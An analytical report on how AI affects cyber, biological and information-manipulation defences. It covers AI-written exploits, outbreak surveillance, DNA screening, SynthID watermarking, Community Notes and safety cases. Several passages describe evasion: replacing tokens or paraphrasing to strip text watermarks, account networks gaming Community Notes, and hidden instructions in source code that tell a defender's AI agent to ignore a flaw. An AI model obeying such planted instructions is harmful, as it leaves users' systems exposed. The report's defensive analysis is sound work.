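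A person still built the system and decided what it should look for, so "no human in the loop" describes only the steps from patch to attack. The server also held stolen data and other hacking programs, and the press accounts don't specify whether this system or another program took the data, or how many of the automatic attacks worked. A comment on the server described the system as a pilot. The discovery shows that someone has automated this kind of attack, but not that the automation is reliable or common.

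The best-documented example of how quickly software flaws can be exploited involves PaperCut, which makes software for managing office printers. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in its print servers before a fix was available. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a larger campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and the security company GreyNoise believes the attackers behind it also used language models. In one organisation, they took control of the whole network within minutes of getting in.

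Although the PaperCut flaw had a negative time-to-exploit, hundreds of organisations could still have avoided the later campaign by installing a fix or taking their print servers offline within four days. It is more worrying that attackers gained full control in minutes, because detection and internal barriers are supposed to give defenders time to react after a break-in.

AI also creates problems for attackers. Autonomous hacking tools tend to leave traces that make them easy to detect, because they "trade stealth for velocity", according to Google's analysts in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The analysts expect this weakness to shrink as the tools improve. Many AI-written exploits also don't work. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP in October, hundreds of broken exploits appeared online, and the security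 community had to spend time checking each one.

Attackers also don't always have to pay for their AI. Criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and use the victims' access to language models. This has cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day, and the worst case cost $1 million before anyone stopped it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, attackers can increase A without spending their own money, and the defender who pays for it may have to cut D.

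### Attacks that never happened

Successful defence is hard to see in these figures. At the average rate of 0.23%, attackers would have exploited two or three of the 1,072 bugs that Google fixed in Chrome 149 and 150. The real number could be several times higher because browser flaws are more valuable than most, but even preventing ten attacks would be hard to distinguish from chance in a total that can jump by ten in a month. Google warns that monthly counts depend heavily on when companies disclose flaws and on single campaigns by attackers.

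The rise in exploited flaws doesn't prove that hardening has failed, because there might have been more without it. Attackers may also have moved to other software as Chrome became harder to attack, which would make Chrome's users safer but leave the total unchanged. To test this, researchers would have to compare exploited flaws in heavily hardened products with those in similar but less hardened ones, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

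Google has a commercial interest in the figures and sees only part of what attackers do. It can study the prompts of people who misuse Gemini, such as a North Korean group that sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws, but not the prompts of someone who runs a model on their own computer. It found exploit_agent because the operator left a server open. More careful attackers are probably missing from its reports, so the reports are better evidence that a technique exists than of how common it is.

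Some of the evidence comes from outside Google. Anyone can check the number of disclosed vulnerabilities against public databases. Huntress and GreyNoise studied the PaperCut attacks independently. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using a free AI hacking tool since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Outsiders cannot check Google's claim to have stopped an attack in May, or its judgement about which flaws AI discovered.

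### Which defenders are falling behind

The largest software makers appear to be keeping pace. They see their code before anyone else, have the resources to search it repeatedly, and in a few cases also control the updates. According to The Business Times, Google itself reported 401 of the 433 vulnerabilities it fixed in a July update to Chrome.

Organisations that use software but don't develop it are in a weaker position, because the fastest-growing kind of attack relies on them being slow to install patches. Lohn notes that small organisations can't afford large security teams or the most talented staff, and that much critical infrastructure in the United States belongs to state and local bodies with many varied systems. AI can help these organisations sort through warnings, but Czarniak cautions that models produce findings much faster than engineers can review them. AI agents also bring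 new risks. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in source code that tell a defender's agent to ignore a flaw.

Czarniak recommends that organisations assume some flaws will be exploited, and focus on keeping machines off the open internet and dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely. These measures work against both zero-days and n-days, and don't depend on patching within a day. They matter most where patching will remain slow. A power company that meets the American grid standards can take 70 days to install a patch on its more important systems, while the large PaperCut campaign and the first attacks on BeyondTrust's software came within four days of disclosure.

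## What can AI add to defences against biological attack?

Shah and colleagues rank biological research as a greater danger than chemical, radiological or nuclear research, and consider defence "especially difficult" in biology. Biological attacks appear to take far fewer resources than defending against them, a contagious disease can spread far beyond its first victims, and the barrier to entry is relatively low. They add that it is still very uncertain how much AI increases the risk.

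### Why a vaccine is not like a patch

Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after China shared the genome of the virus. The US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December, eleven months later. Trials and building production lines took most of that time. Health workers then had to give each person two injections, and many people refused.

A software company can patch millions of machines overnight and withdraw the patch if it causes trouble. Regulators require much more testing for medicines that are injected, because an injection can't be undone. The disease keeps spreading during that testing. If infections double every four days and nothing slows them, they increase about 180-fold in a month.

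AI tools that design vaccines speed up a step that took Moderna two days for its COVID-19 vaccine. They could save more time with a less familiar virus, or with antibodies and drugs, which take longer to design. But they don't shorten clinical trials or manufacturing.

Offence-dominance doesn't make an attack easy to carry out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. Some defences, such as masks, clean indoor air and isolating the sick, work even when nobody knows which germ is spreading. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center argues for "deterrence by resilience", in which a country prepares so well that adversaries lose confidence in a biological attack. This could deter a government that wants a strategic advantage, but it would have less effect on someone who doesn't care whether the attack achieves anything.

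### Scanning the news for outbreaks

Shah and colleagues suggest using EPIWATCH, a system Raina MacIntyre created at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, to spot pandemics early. People often mention an outbreak online before health authorities announce it, and EPIWATCH looks for those mentions. According to UNSW's *Placing Australia at the forefront of digital public health* (2024), it scans millions of items, including local news and social media, in more than 46 languages.

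If a local paper reported that a dozen workers on one farm had a fever and a cough, EPIWATCH would collect the article and extract the place, the symptoms and any deaths. An epidemiologist would then check the entry and correct any mistakes, and the software would learn from the corrections. More recent versions also use language models built on OpenAI's technology, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*.

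*EPIWATCH, an artificial intelligence early-warning system* (2025) describes the system as "proven" to give early signals before official detection. The evidence from COVID-19, the obvious test, is weaker. For *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* (2020), Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues searched Chinese sources after the event for reports of pneumonia or severe respiratory illness. They found 11 from October to December 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018, so counting reports would not have revealed the outbreak.

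Even with hindsight, the search found only one article that stood out, and it was ambiguous. On 22 November, 39 days before China notified the World Health Organization (WHO), a Wuhan newspaper wrote that a helicopter had brought in a patient with severe, unexplained pneumonia from a city 325 kilometres away. Nobody has established that the patient had COVID-19. By 30 December Wuhan had 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, and the local media had reported none of them. An item from 26 December about a suspected new coronavirus had disappeared. Kpozehouen and colleagues suspect censorship, which a system that reads public sources can't overcome.

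Language coverage is easier to improve. *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria* found that after EPIWATCH added Nigerian Pidgin, it recorded 112 outbreak reports in Nigeria in March 2024, compared with a median of 27 for March in earlier years. The comparison overstates the effect of the new language because Nigeria had a large diphtheria epidemic at the time, and diphtheria reports rose from none to 12. The figures also count reports, not confirmed outbreaks.

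False alarms are the main drawback of such systems. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems*, a 2013 study, tested several on bird flu events in March 2010. Individual systems detected 38% to 72% of the events, and together they detected 93%. But only 3% to 24% of their alerts were real, so staff had to check four to 33 alerts for each true event.

Newer figures are better but hard to generalise. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* cites a system whose alerts were right 76.9% of the time and came a median of 9.3 days before official confirmation, but cautions against expecting the same results elsewhere. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) pooled studies of many kinds of warning system and estimated that 36% of alerts were real, with an uncertainty range of 14% to 66%. That average isn't very useful because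 it combines systems as different as a community scheme for Ebola in Sierra Leone, at 5.6%, and a text-message system in Yemen, at 95.3%. The review also has only one author, and one of its tables contains the words "Conversation History", apparently left over from a chatbot.

Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance* that evaluators lack a record of when outbreaks really began. Influenza is an exception because laboratories around the world count it. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* describes a test of two surveillance systems against those counts. The test treated a detection as timely if it came within two weeks of the official start of an outbreak. Influenza returns every year, so doing well on it is little evidence that a system would notice something new.

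Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that it had overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point its estimate was more than double the official one. Healthy people searching for flu when it was in the news could skew the estimates, as could Google's changes to its search engine. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

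Asking people nearby is a cheap way to deal with false alarms. EpiCore is a network of health experts who answer questions about events in their area. When local media reported a rash among fishermen in Senegal in November 2021, members replied within 24 hours and helped to rule out a false alarm, according to *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats*. Such people matter more as AI increases the number of possible signals to check.

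EPIWATCH, a system that governments are supposed to rely on, has few customers. UNSW, which is looking for investors in it, lists two paying subscribers, 14 peer-reviewed publications, and selection for tenders by the British government and the Gulf states' disease-control centre.

### Looking for exponential growth in sewage

In metagenomic sequencing, a laboratory reads fragments of genetic material directly from sewage, so detection doesn't depend on anyone writing about an illness. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium, 2021) proposed doing this continuously with wastewater and waterways around the world. Such a network would miss a germ whose genetic material doesn't reach the water.

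The method works because an outbreak has a recognisable growth pattern. If infections double every four days, the virus's share of the genetic material in the sewage grows by about 19% a day, while most other shares rise and fall around a steady level. The software can detect this sustained growth in a fragment's share without identifying the fragment.

Detecting an outbreak earlier gives more time to respond. Suppose one system detects it when 1% of people have been infected and another detects it at 0.2%. Infections must grow fivefold between those levels, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, doublings. At four days per doubling, the more sensitive system gives about nine more days of warning. In a city of a million, it would raise the alarm after 2,000 infections instead of 10,000.

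Slow laboratory work can cancel much of the gain. If a week passes between taking the sample and reading the result, the outbreak more than triples, so an alarm at 0.2% reaches officials when about 0.7% of people have been infected.

The sensitivity depends on how many fragments the laboratory reads. Suppose, to use made-up but reasonable numbers, that when 1% of people are infected, one fragment in ten million comes from the virus. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments a day will then see about 100 from the virus. If only 0.2% are infected, it will see about 20, and it would have to read five billion to see 100. The true share of viral fragments varies by orders of magnitude, because people shed much more of some viruses into sewage than of others, and laboratories prepare samples differently.

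Those 100 fragments are less helpful if the virus is unknown. A coronavirus genome is about 30,000 letters long and a fragment typically covers about 300 of them, so 100 fragments cover any one stretch of the genome about once a day. If the virus is known, software can count all 100 together, but otherwise it has to work out that many different sequences, each appearing about once, belong to the same organism.

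Chance also produces apparent growth. The odds of a fragment's count rising from 50 to 100 in four days through random variation are roughly one in 30,000, but if the software follows a billion different fragments, this will happen to about 30,000 of them. Few will double again over the next four days, so waiting removes most of the false alarms but uses up four of the nine days. Some of the remaining growth will be real but harmless, such as bacteria that multiply in the pipes after rain.

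AI could help most with sorting genetic sequences to find possible threats. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, an essay for the American think tank IFP, Grimm imagines a model trained on months of past data that searches billions of fragments a day from aircraft wastewater and flags a few hundred unusual sequences for closer study. Grimm expects AI agents to take on more of the detailed analysis, which specialists now do with existing software. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), other models can choose where to sample so that a monitoring network detects a new germ sooner. The review also lists weak points: unrepresentative samples, incomplete reference databases, sequencing errors and places that nobody monitors.

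Sequencing is no longer prohibitively expensive. In 2022 Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, launched one that it said could read a human genome for as little as $200. A reliable reading of a genome covers about 100 billion letters, so a billion fragments of 300 letters would cost about $600 at that price. Daily sequencing at one site would cost about $220,000 a year for a billion fragments a day and $1.1 million for five billion, not counting staff, transport and preparation. Doubling the number of fragments detects the outbreak only one doubling time earlier, four days here, so the first few billion are the best value.

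Few governments have bought metagenomic sequencing at scale. *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*, an undated American policy proposal, says that no US government program uses it at scale, although American companies dominate the market for the machines. The Institute for Progress thinks the country could transform its ability to detect new germs within two to three years by combining sequencing with frontier AI models.

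### Reporting infections by phone

The closest precedents for the privacy-preserving reporting system that Shah and colleagues propose are the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic, many of which used technology that Google helped to build.

In May 2020 Apple and Google released software that lets phones exchange random, frequently changing codes over Bluetooth. If a user tested positive, the health service gave them permission to publish their phone's codes. Other phones downloaded the published codes and checked for matches themselves, so neither the companies nor the government learned who had met whom.

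England and Wales used this software in an app that they launched in September 2020. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the period up to the end of 2020, when about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used the app regularly and it sent around 1.7 million warnings telling people to stay at home. The paper estimates that the app prevented about 284,000 cases by one method and 594,000 by another. The app was useful even though only about 6% of the people it warned went on to develop symptoms and test positive, a rate similar to that for contacts found by human tracers.

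The NHS COVID-19 app arrived six months after the first lockdown, and a system already in place when an attack began would do better. Adoption matters too, since each additional percentage point of the population using the app cut cases by 0.8% or 2.3%, depending on the method of estimation. People use such an app only if they trust it, and governments can lose that trust. Singapore told its citizens that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only for tracing contacts, then acknowledged in January 2021 that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations.

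The proposed system would also have to work in the first weeks of a new disease, before a test exists. The pandemic apps sent a warning only after a laboratory had confirmed an infection, which prevented prank reports. Without a test, people could report only symptoms, which often resemble those of flu, and an attacker or prankster could file thousands of false reports. Requiring users to prove their identity would reduce this but also weaken their privacy. AI might help to spot implausible patterns among the reports, but the pandemic apps didn't need it, and the hard problems here are testing and trust.

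### Screening DNA orders

Biologists order custom-made DNA from companies. Most leading suppliers check each order against lists of dangerous sequences, and staff examine the near matches. Under American guidance, suppliers should also verify that the customer is a legitimate scientist. This screening may be the biological defence that AI can improve soonest, but Shah and colleagues mention it as an example of monitoring from another industry and don't include it among their proposals for societal readiness.

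Researchers at Microsoft found a weakness in how screening software handled AI-redesigned proteins, and spent two years working with others to fix it. Wittmann and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025. The improved software detected on average 97% of the AI-designed proteins that were most likely to work like the dangerous originals. The researchers didn't make the proteins but estimated by computer which ones would work, so the figure measures the software's performance and not the real danger.

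This is a rare biological defence that developers can update like software, because improvements have to reach only the companies that screen orders, not billions of people. Wittmann and colleagues also handled disclosure more cautiously than software makers usually do. They warned the screening companies before publishing and placed the sensitive data with IBBIS, a non-profit that vets anyone who requests it.

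Screening protects the public only if every supplier does it. According to another Belfer Center report, American rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind all private companies. A law could close this gap without any advance in AI. A bill before the US Senate, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would make screening mandatory.

### What Google has built for biosecurity

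Google's best-known contribution to biology is AlphaFold, a general research tool that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) covered how to release it safely. *Our approach to bioresilience*, which Google DeepMind published on 16 July 2026 with Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug design, describes a dedicated programme to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, with more than 15 partnerships over the previous year.

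AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026) names some of the partners, including the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, the UK AI Security Institute and CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines. It also makes clear how early most of the work is:

| Work | Purpose | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, with the company Pacific Biosciences | More accurate sequencing | Research collaboration that has improved accuracy |
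| AlphaGenome, a model of how DNA functions | Identifying germs from their sequence | Exploratory |
| SynthID for DNA | Marking AI-designed sequences so that DNA suppliers can recognise them | Exploratory |
| AlphaFold 3 at Lawrence Livermore | Antibodies that work against a whole family of viruses | Planned |
| Co-Scientist, a research agent | Helping selected scientists, including some at US national laboratories | Access being widened |
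| Isomorphic Labs' outbreak unit | Designing drugs and other countermeasures quickly in an outbreak | Established |

The sequencing work matches Shah and colleagues' proposals most closely. Better algorithms make each fragment more useful, and cheaper sequencing would let a laboratory read more of them. But as AI News points out, a working network of sampling sites in the regions where new diseases are likely to emerge requires much more than a more accurate machine.

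A DNA supplier could use the SynthID for DNA watermark to recognise a design from a model whose maker had added one. The absence of a watermark would prove nothing, since most DNA sequences come from nature and other models may not add one, and better engineering won't remove this limit. Google DeepMind's longer-term aim is to predict from a sequence's function whether it is dangerous. This would be more useful, but the company calls it an open technical challenge.

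Neither account of the programme reports that these tools have detected an outbreak or produced a drug for one, which is unsurprising after a year. Google's software programme, by contrast, had 72 accepted fixes after six months of CodeMender. The biology programme has so far announced partnerships, access to models and a pledge of $7 million for infectious-disease research in Asia. Google DeepMind plans to widen the partnerships over the next six to twelve months, but hasn't said how to measure whether they are working.

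Google gives the models to trusted researchers and governments as "low-risk" restricted releases, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that the company's models had not reached the critical level of biological capability at which it would withhold a launch unless suitable safeguards were in place.

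### What others are paying for

Like Google, OpenAI is mainly supplying models and relying on others to turn them into defences. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, offers vetted developers help building biodefence tools and gives selected American and allied public-health bodies more access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model. The company's stated aim, in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, is to strengthen society's preparedness faster than AI increases the risk. In 2025 it also led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up.

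Public funding is much larger and less certain. An Australian government research council paid for EPIWATCH's early work. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the kind that Moderna had designed in two days. The projects were worth nearly $500 million, about 70 times Google's pledge for Asia.

Google DeepMind seems to recognise that the slow steps lie outside its own work. According to AI News, its recommendations to American policymakers include vaccine factories that stay ready between emergencies, clinical-trial networks set up in advance and faster routes to approval. It also wants mandatory screening of DNA orders, and metagenomic sequencing at transport hubs and in dense cities. All of these depend on legislation or public funding, and as of July 2026 Congress had passed none of the bills the company supports.

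## What can AI add to defences against scams and manipulation?

Google DeepMind's plan cites the company's SynthID watermark as an example of an anti-scam tool and X's Community Notes as a model for fighting misinformation. Both already exist, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

### How SynthID marks text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID changes only how the software draws the token, using a method called tournament sampling (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

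Suppose the model has written "The weather tomorrow will be" and gives "sunny" a probability of 50%, "warm" 30% and "mild" 20%. A simplified version with one round works like this:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed.
2. The seed gives every word a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. Here "sunny" gets 0, and "warm" and "mild" get 1.
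3. The software draws two candidates using the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If they tie, it picks one at random.

"Sunny" now wins only if both draws produce it, which happens 25% of the time instead of 50%. After a different set of four words, "sunny" might be the only word to score 1, and would then win 75% of the time. Averaged over all seeds, each word keeps the probability the model gave it. The real system uses a knockout tournament, generally with 30 rounds in the published experiments, with separate scores for each round.

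The detector needs the key and the passage but not the model. It recalculates the scores of the words in the passage and averages them. For T tokens and m rounds:

Score = (1 / mT) × the sum of all the tokens' scores in all rounds

Human writing has an average score of about 0.5, because its author chose the words without regard to the scores. Marked text averages more. In the weather example, the two draws produce the same word 38% of the time, and the expected score is then 0.5. The other 62% of the time, the higher of the two scores averages 0.75. The overall average is 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.75, or about 0.66.

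### Why short, predictable or reworded text escapes

The gap between 0.5 and 0.66 is hard to see in a few words, because chance alone can produce it. If the model is nearly certain of the next word, both draws usually produce that word and the gap almost disappears. This table gives rough detection rates for the one-round version, with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human passages:

| Length | Every word as open as in the weather example | Model 90% sure of every word |
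|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 15% | 3% |
| 100 words | 80% | 8% |
| 400 words | Nearly 100% | 30% |

The real system does better because its 30 rounds provide more evidence per word, but it has the same weaknesses. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, so their text may be harder to detect.

Rewording also weakens the mark. Each seed depends on the previous four tokens, so replacing one token spoils its own score and the scores of the next four. Someone who replaced every fifth token would erase the mark. A scammer could instead ask a model that doesn't watermark its output to paraphrase the text. Attackers may also be able to forge the mark, which would make a person's writing look like AI output.

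In Google's live test of whether the system made Gemini's answers worse, Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which is within the range of chance. In a separate test on a smaller model, marking slowed text generation by 0.57%. These results show that a company can mark text with little slowdown and without annoying its users, but the tests didn't measure how often a detector would recognise Gemini's text after people had edited it and posted it online.

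### SynthID in 2026

SynthID marks images by slightly changing their pixels, and audio by changing the sound wave. In May 2026 Google said it had marked over 100 billion images and videos, and OpenAI, Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs agreed to adopt the system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026). By October the total had passed 180 billion.

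That month Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. According to International Business Times Australia's *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*, it recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and support for Apple's images is planned. People make about a million checks a day. The number of marked images and videos has grown by an average of roughly 570 million a day since May, so people check only a tiny fraction of them.

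The detector looks only for the mark, so it finds nothing in a picture from a generator that doesn't add one. Centrum.cz's *Google pustil SynthID Detector ke každému a zdarma* (2026) lists Midjourney and Stable Diffusion among the generators that need not add it. Heavy cropping, added noise and repeated compression can also damage the mark. When the detector finds the mark, it can't distinguish a wholly artificial picture from a real photograph that someone edited with an AI tool. Google has not disclosed the detector's accuracy, according to The Geek's *Google запустила сайт для проверки изображений, видео и аудио на ИИ*.

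The public site can't check text, although TechCabal's *What is SynthID, and how does it detect AI-generated images?* (2026) says the earlier version could. OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT's answers only for users in the EU, where the AI Act requires companies to make AI output detectable, according to UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту*. A watermarking law is hard to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model, because the software that picks the words also adds the text watermark, and that person can leave it out.

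Proving that a picture is genuine avoids some of these problems. Photographs taken on Google's Pixel 10 phones carry Content Credentials, a record of how a camera or program made a file, and Meta has confirmed that it will label such pictures on Instagram. But social networks sometimes strip out the record when people upload files, and most genuine pictures never had one.

### Scams

Even a perfect watermark detector would identify AI output, not fraud. Banks also use AI to write messages, and criminals can write convincing lies without it. SynthID is most useful when the deception depends on an AI-generated fake, such as a video of a company's director ordering a payment.

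In June 2026 Google sued a Chinese network that it accused of using Gemini to defraud Americans. According to The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* (2026), the network sent 2.5 million messages in two weeks, with links to 9,000 websites posing as the postal service, a toll system and others. Many scam messages, such as a 20-word demand for an unpaid toll, are too short for reliable detection, and recipients are unlikely to check them anyway. Google instead asked the court for an order that would help companies and the police seize the websites' addresses. The FBI linked $893 million of 2025's roughly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to AI, about 4%. The true share could be higher, since victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI.

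Google has reported more results from filtering. It blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and says its Gemini-based tools caught more than 99% of the ads that broke its rules before anyone saw them, according to TechRadar's *Google claims Gemini AI helped it block over 8.3 billion malicious ads*. If the 99% applies to that total, up to 83 million ads appeared before Google removed them. These figures exclude rule-breaking ads that Google never detected.

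Google's Scam Detection uses a small Gemini model on the phone to analyse calls as they happen, without sending the audio to Google. If a caller claiming to be from a bank presses the owner to move money urgently, the phone sounds a warning. Google said in October 2025 that Android's protections stopped over 10 billion suspected scam calls and messages a month. It also cited a survey it had commissioned from the pollster YouGov, in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report receiving no scam texts in the previous week. Neither figure measures the effect of the call warnings alone, and Google does not appear to have published how often the warnings are wrong or how much money they save.

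### How Community Notes chooses what to show

On X, volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide, so X publishes a note only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software learns each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. At its core is this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

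Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is in general. The last term is high when the rater's viewpoint (f_u) and the note's (f_n) lean the same way. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings and publishes a note if i_n reaches about 0.40.

Suppose 900 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning people rate two notes:

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | Average of the two groups |
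|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| Note B | 80% | 70% | 79% | 75% |

Note A would win a vote, but the formula attributes most of its support to shared politics, so its general helpfulness depends on something closer to the last column. If raters give an average note 0.3, i_n is about 0.2 for Note A and 0.45 for Note B, and only Note B appears. The real system also pulls i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings.

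The rule protects against a one-sided crowd, but it keeps many accurate notes hidden, including notes on false election claims, where the two camps are least likely to agree. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X did not show the notes on 209 of them (74%).

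### Speed, and notes written by AI

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimated that a published note cut further reposts by about 46%, but reposts over a post's whole life by only about 11%. The difference implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared, so an instant note might have prevented four times as many. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced community notes widely, and suspected that the notes came too late.

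AI can shorten the time it takes to write notes. X began letting AI programs propose notes in 2025, but people still rate them. Li and Bakker (2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*) had a language model write about 1,600 notes for X over three months. Raters with different political views scored them higher than notes that people had written for the same posts. This is strong evidence that models can write good notes, because the raters were X's ordinary volunteers judging real posts. Faster writing doesn't remove the wait for enough ratings, and too many AI notes could lengthen it, as AI bug reports did for software maintainers.

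Extending Community Notes to the whole internet, as the plan suggests, would raise another problem because most websites have no volunteers to rate anything. A chatbot that checks claims on request could work anywhere, but it may repeat false claims. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from the video, which had links to Russia.

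### How persuasive AI has become

Both tools on the plan's list deal with content that people can inspect. AI can also persuade people in private conversations, where nobody else can attach a note. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with people in 18,978 conversations. The people included world-championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. Some chose their topics, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses, but the AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

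The AI's advantage came mostly from producing more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A company that runs a chatbot could therefore make it less persuasive by slowing it down and shortening its answers, though a manipulator with his own model wouldn't do this. Fact-checking also looks more useful if persuasion relies on a large number of claims. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But a person who receives twenty claims in a minute can't check them all, so the checking would have to be automatic.

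AI's ability to persuade can also help defenders. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4, which responded to the evidence they gave for it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and someone who distrusts AI companies might not.

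### Influence operations run with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2026 that a commercial contractor was using Gemini to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts from remotely controlled phones. According to Riley, a separate platform aimed at political opinion in Europe and the Middle East prompted its image generator to add camera flaws to make the pictures look like phone snapshots. Such flaws may fool a person, but a detector could still find a SynthID mark if the generator had added one and it survived the editing.

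The number of accounts in a campaign is a poor guide to its influence. In June, OpenAI banned two groups of Chinese accounts that were posting about American technology policy, and rated both in the lowest category on an impact scale because their posts hardly spread. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

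The most successful operation that OpenAI has reported relied on people. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* describes the operation, a Russian campaign that set up a false research centre in Latin America. Its local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, interviewed real experts and wrote reports. OpenAI placed the campaign in its second-highest category because it had probably prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. In a separate Iranian campaign, about a dozen real news outlets published nearly 100 articles under seven invented names. A watermark would have done little against either campaign, because the Russian reports contained human work, and an editor who learned that AI had polished an article would still not know that its author was invented.

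OpenAI could see both campaigns because the operators used ChatGPT, and the Russian operators even used it for their internal reports. If operators ran their own model, outlets would have to verify contributors' identities themselves.

Large networks of accounts could also attack Community Notes directly. An operator's accounts could spend months rating notes like ordinary left- and right-leaning users, then all rate an accurate note as unhelpful, so that both sides would appear to reject it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong et al., 2025) found in simulations that hostile raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could suppress notes they targeted. X requires contributors to verify a phone number, but this is a weaker obstacle for an operator who already runs a phone farm.

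## How much can hardening count when a developer decides to release a model?

If hospitals, banks and power companies are harder to attack, a model that helps attackers is less dangerous. A developer could therefore argue that society's defences make it safe to release a model that would otherwise be too risky. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper allows for this argument but gives no guidance on how much weight to give it.

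### Two kinds of safety case

Shah and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from a British Ministry of Defence standard, which requires evidence that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Society's defences are part of that environment. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse.

In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with the model, so the developer uses substitute tasks, such as exam questions on how to make a pathogen. If the model does badly on them, the developer concludes that it would be little help in building a real weapon. The testers have to try about as hard as a determined attacker would, because better prompts and tools can bring out abilities that a quick test misses.

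Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer needs a control safety case, an argument that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. The main safeguards are refusal training, monitoring, restricted access and protection of the model weights. Shah and colleagues mention societal readiness last, as a way to keep severe harm difficult even for people with AI help.

Hardening could also affect the inability case. Developers set a capability threshold at the point where a model would significantly increase someone's power to cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues expect these thresholds to change, partly because society's infrastructure is adapting to AI. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the ability to break into a typical power company's control systems. If power companies fix the flaws that such models exploit, a model that once crossed the threshold may fall below it,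 and the developer could release it without a control safety case.

### What the red team leaves out

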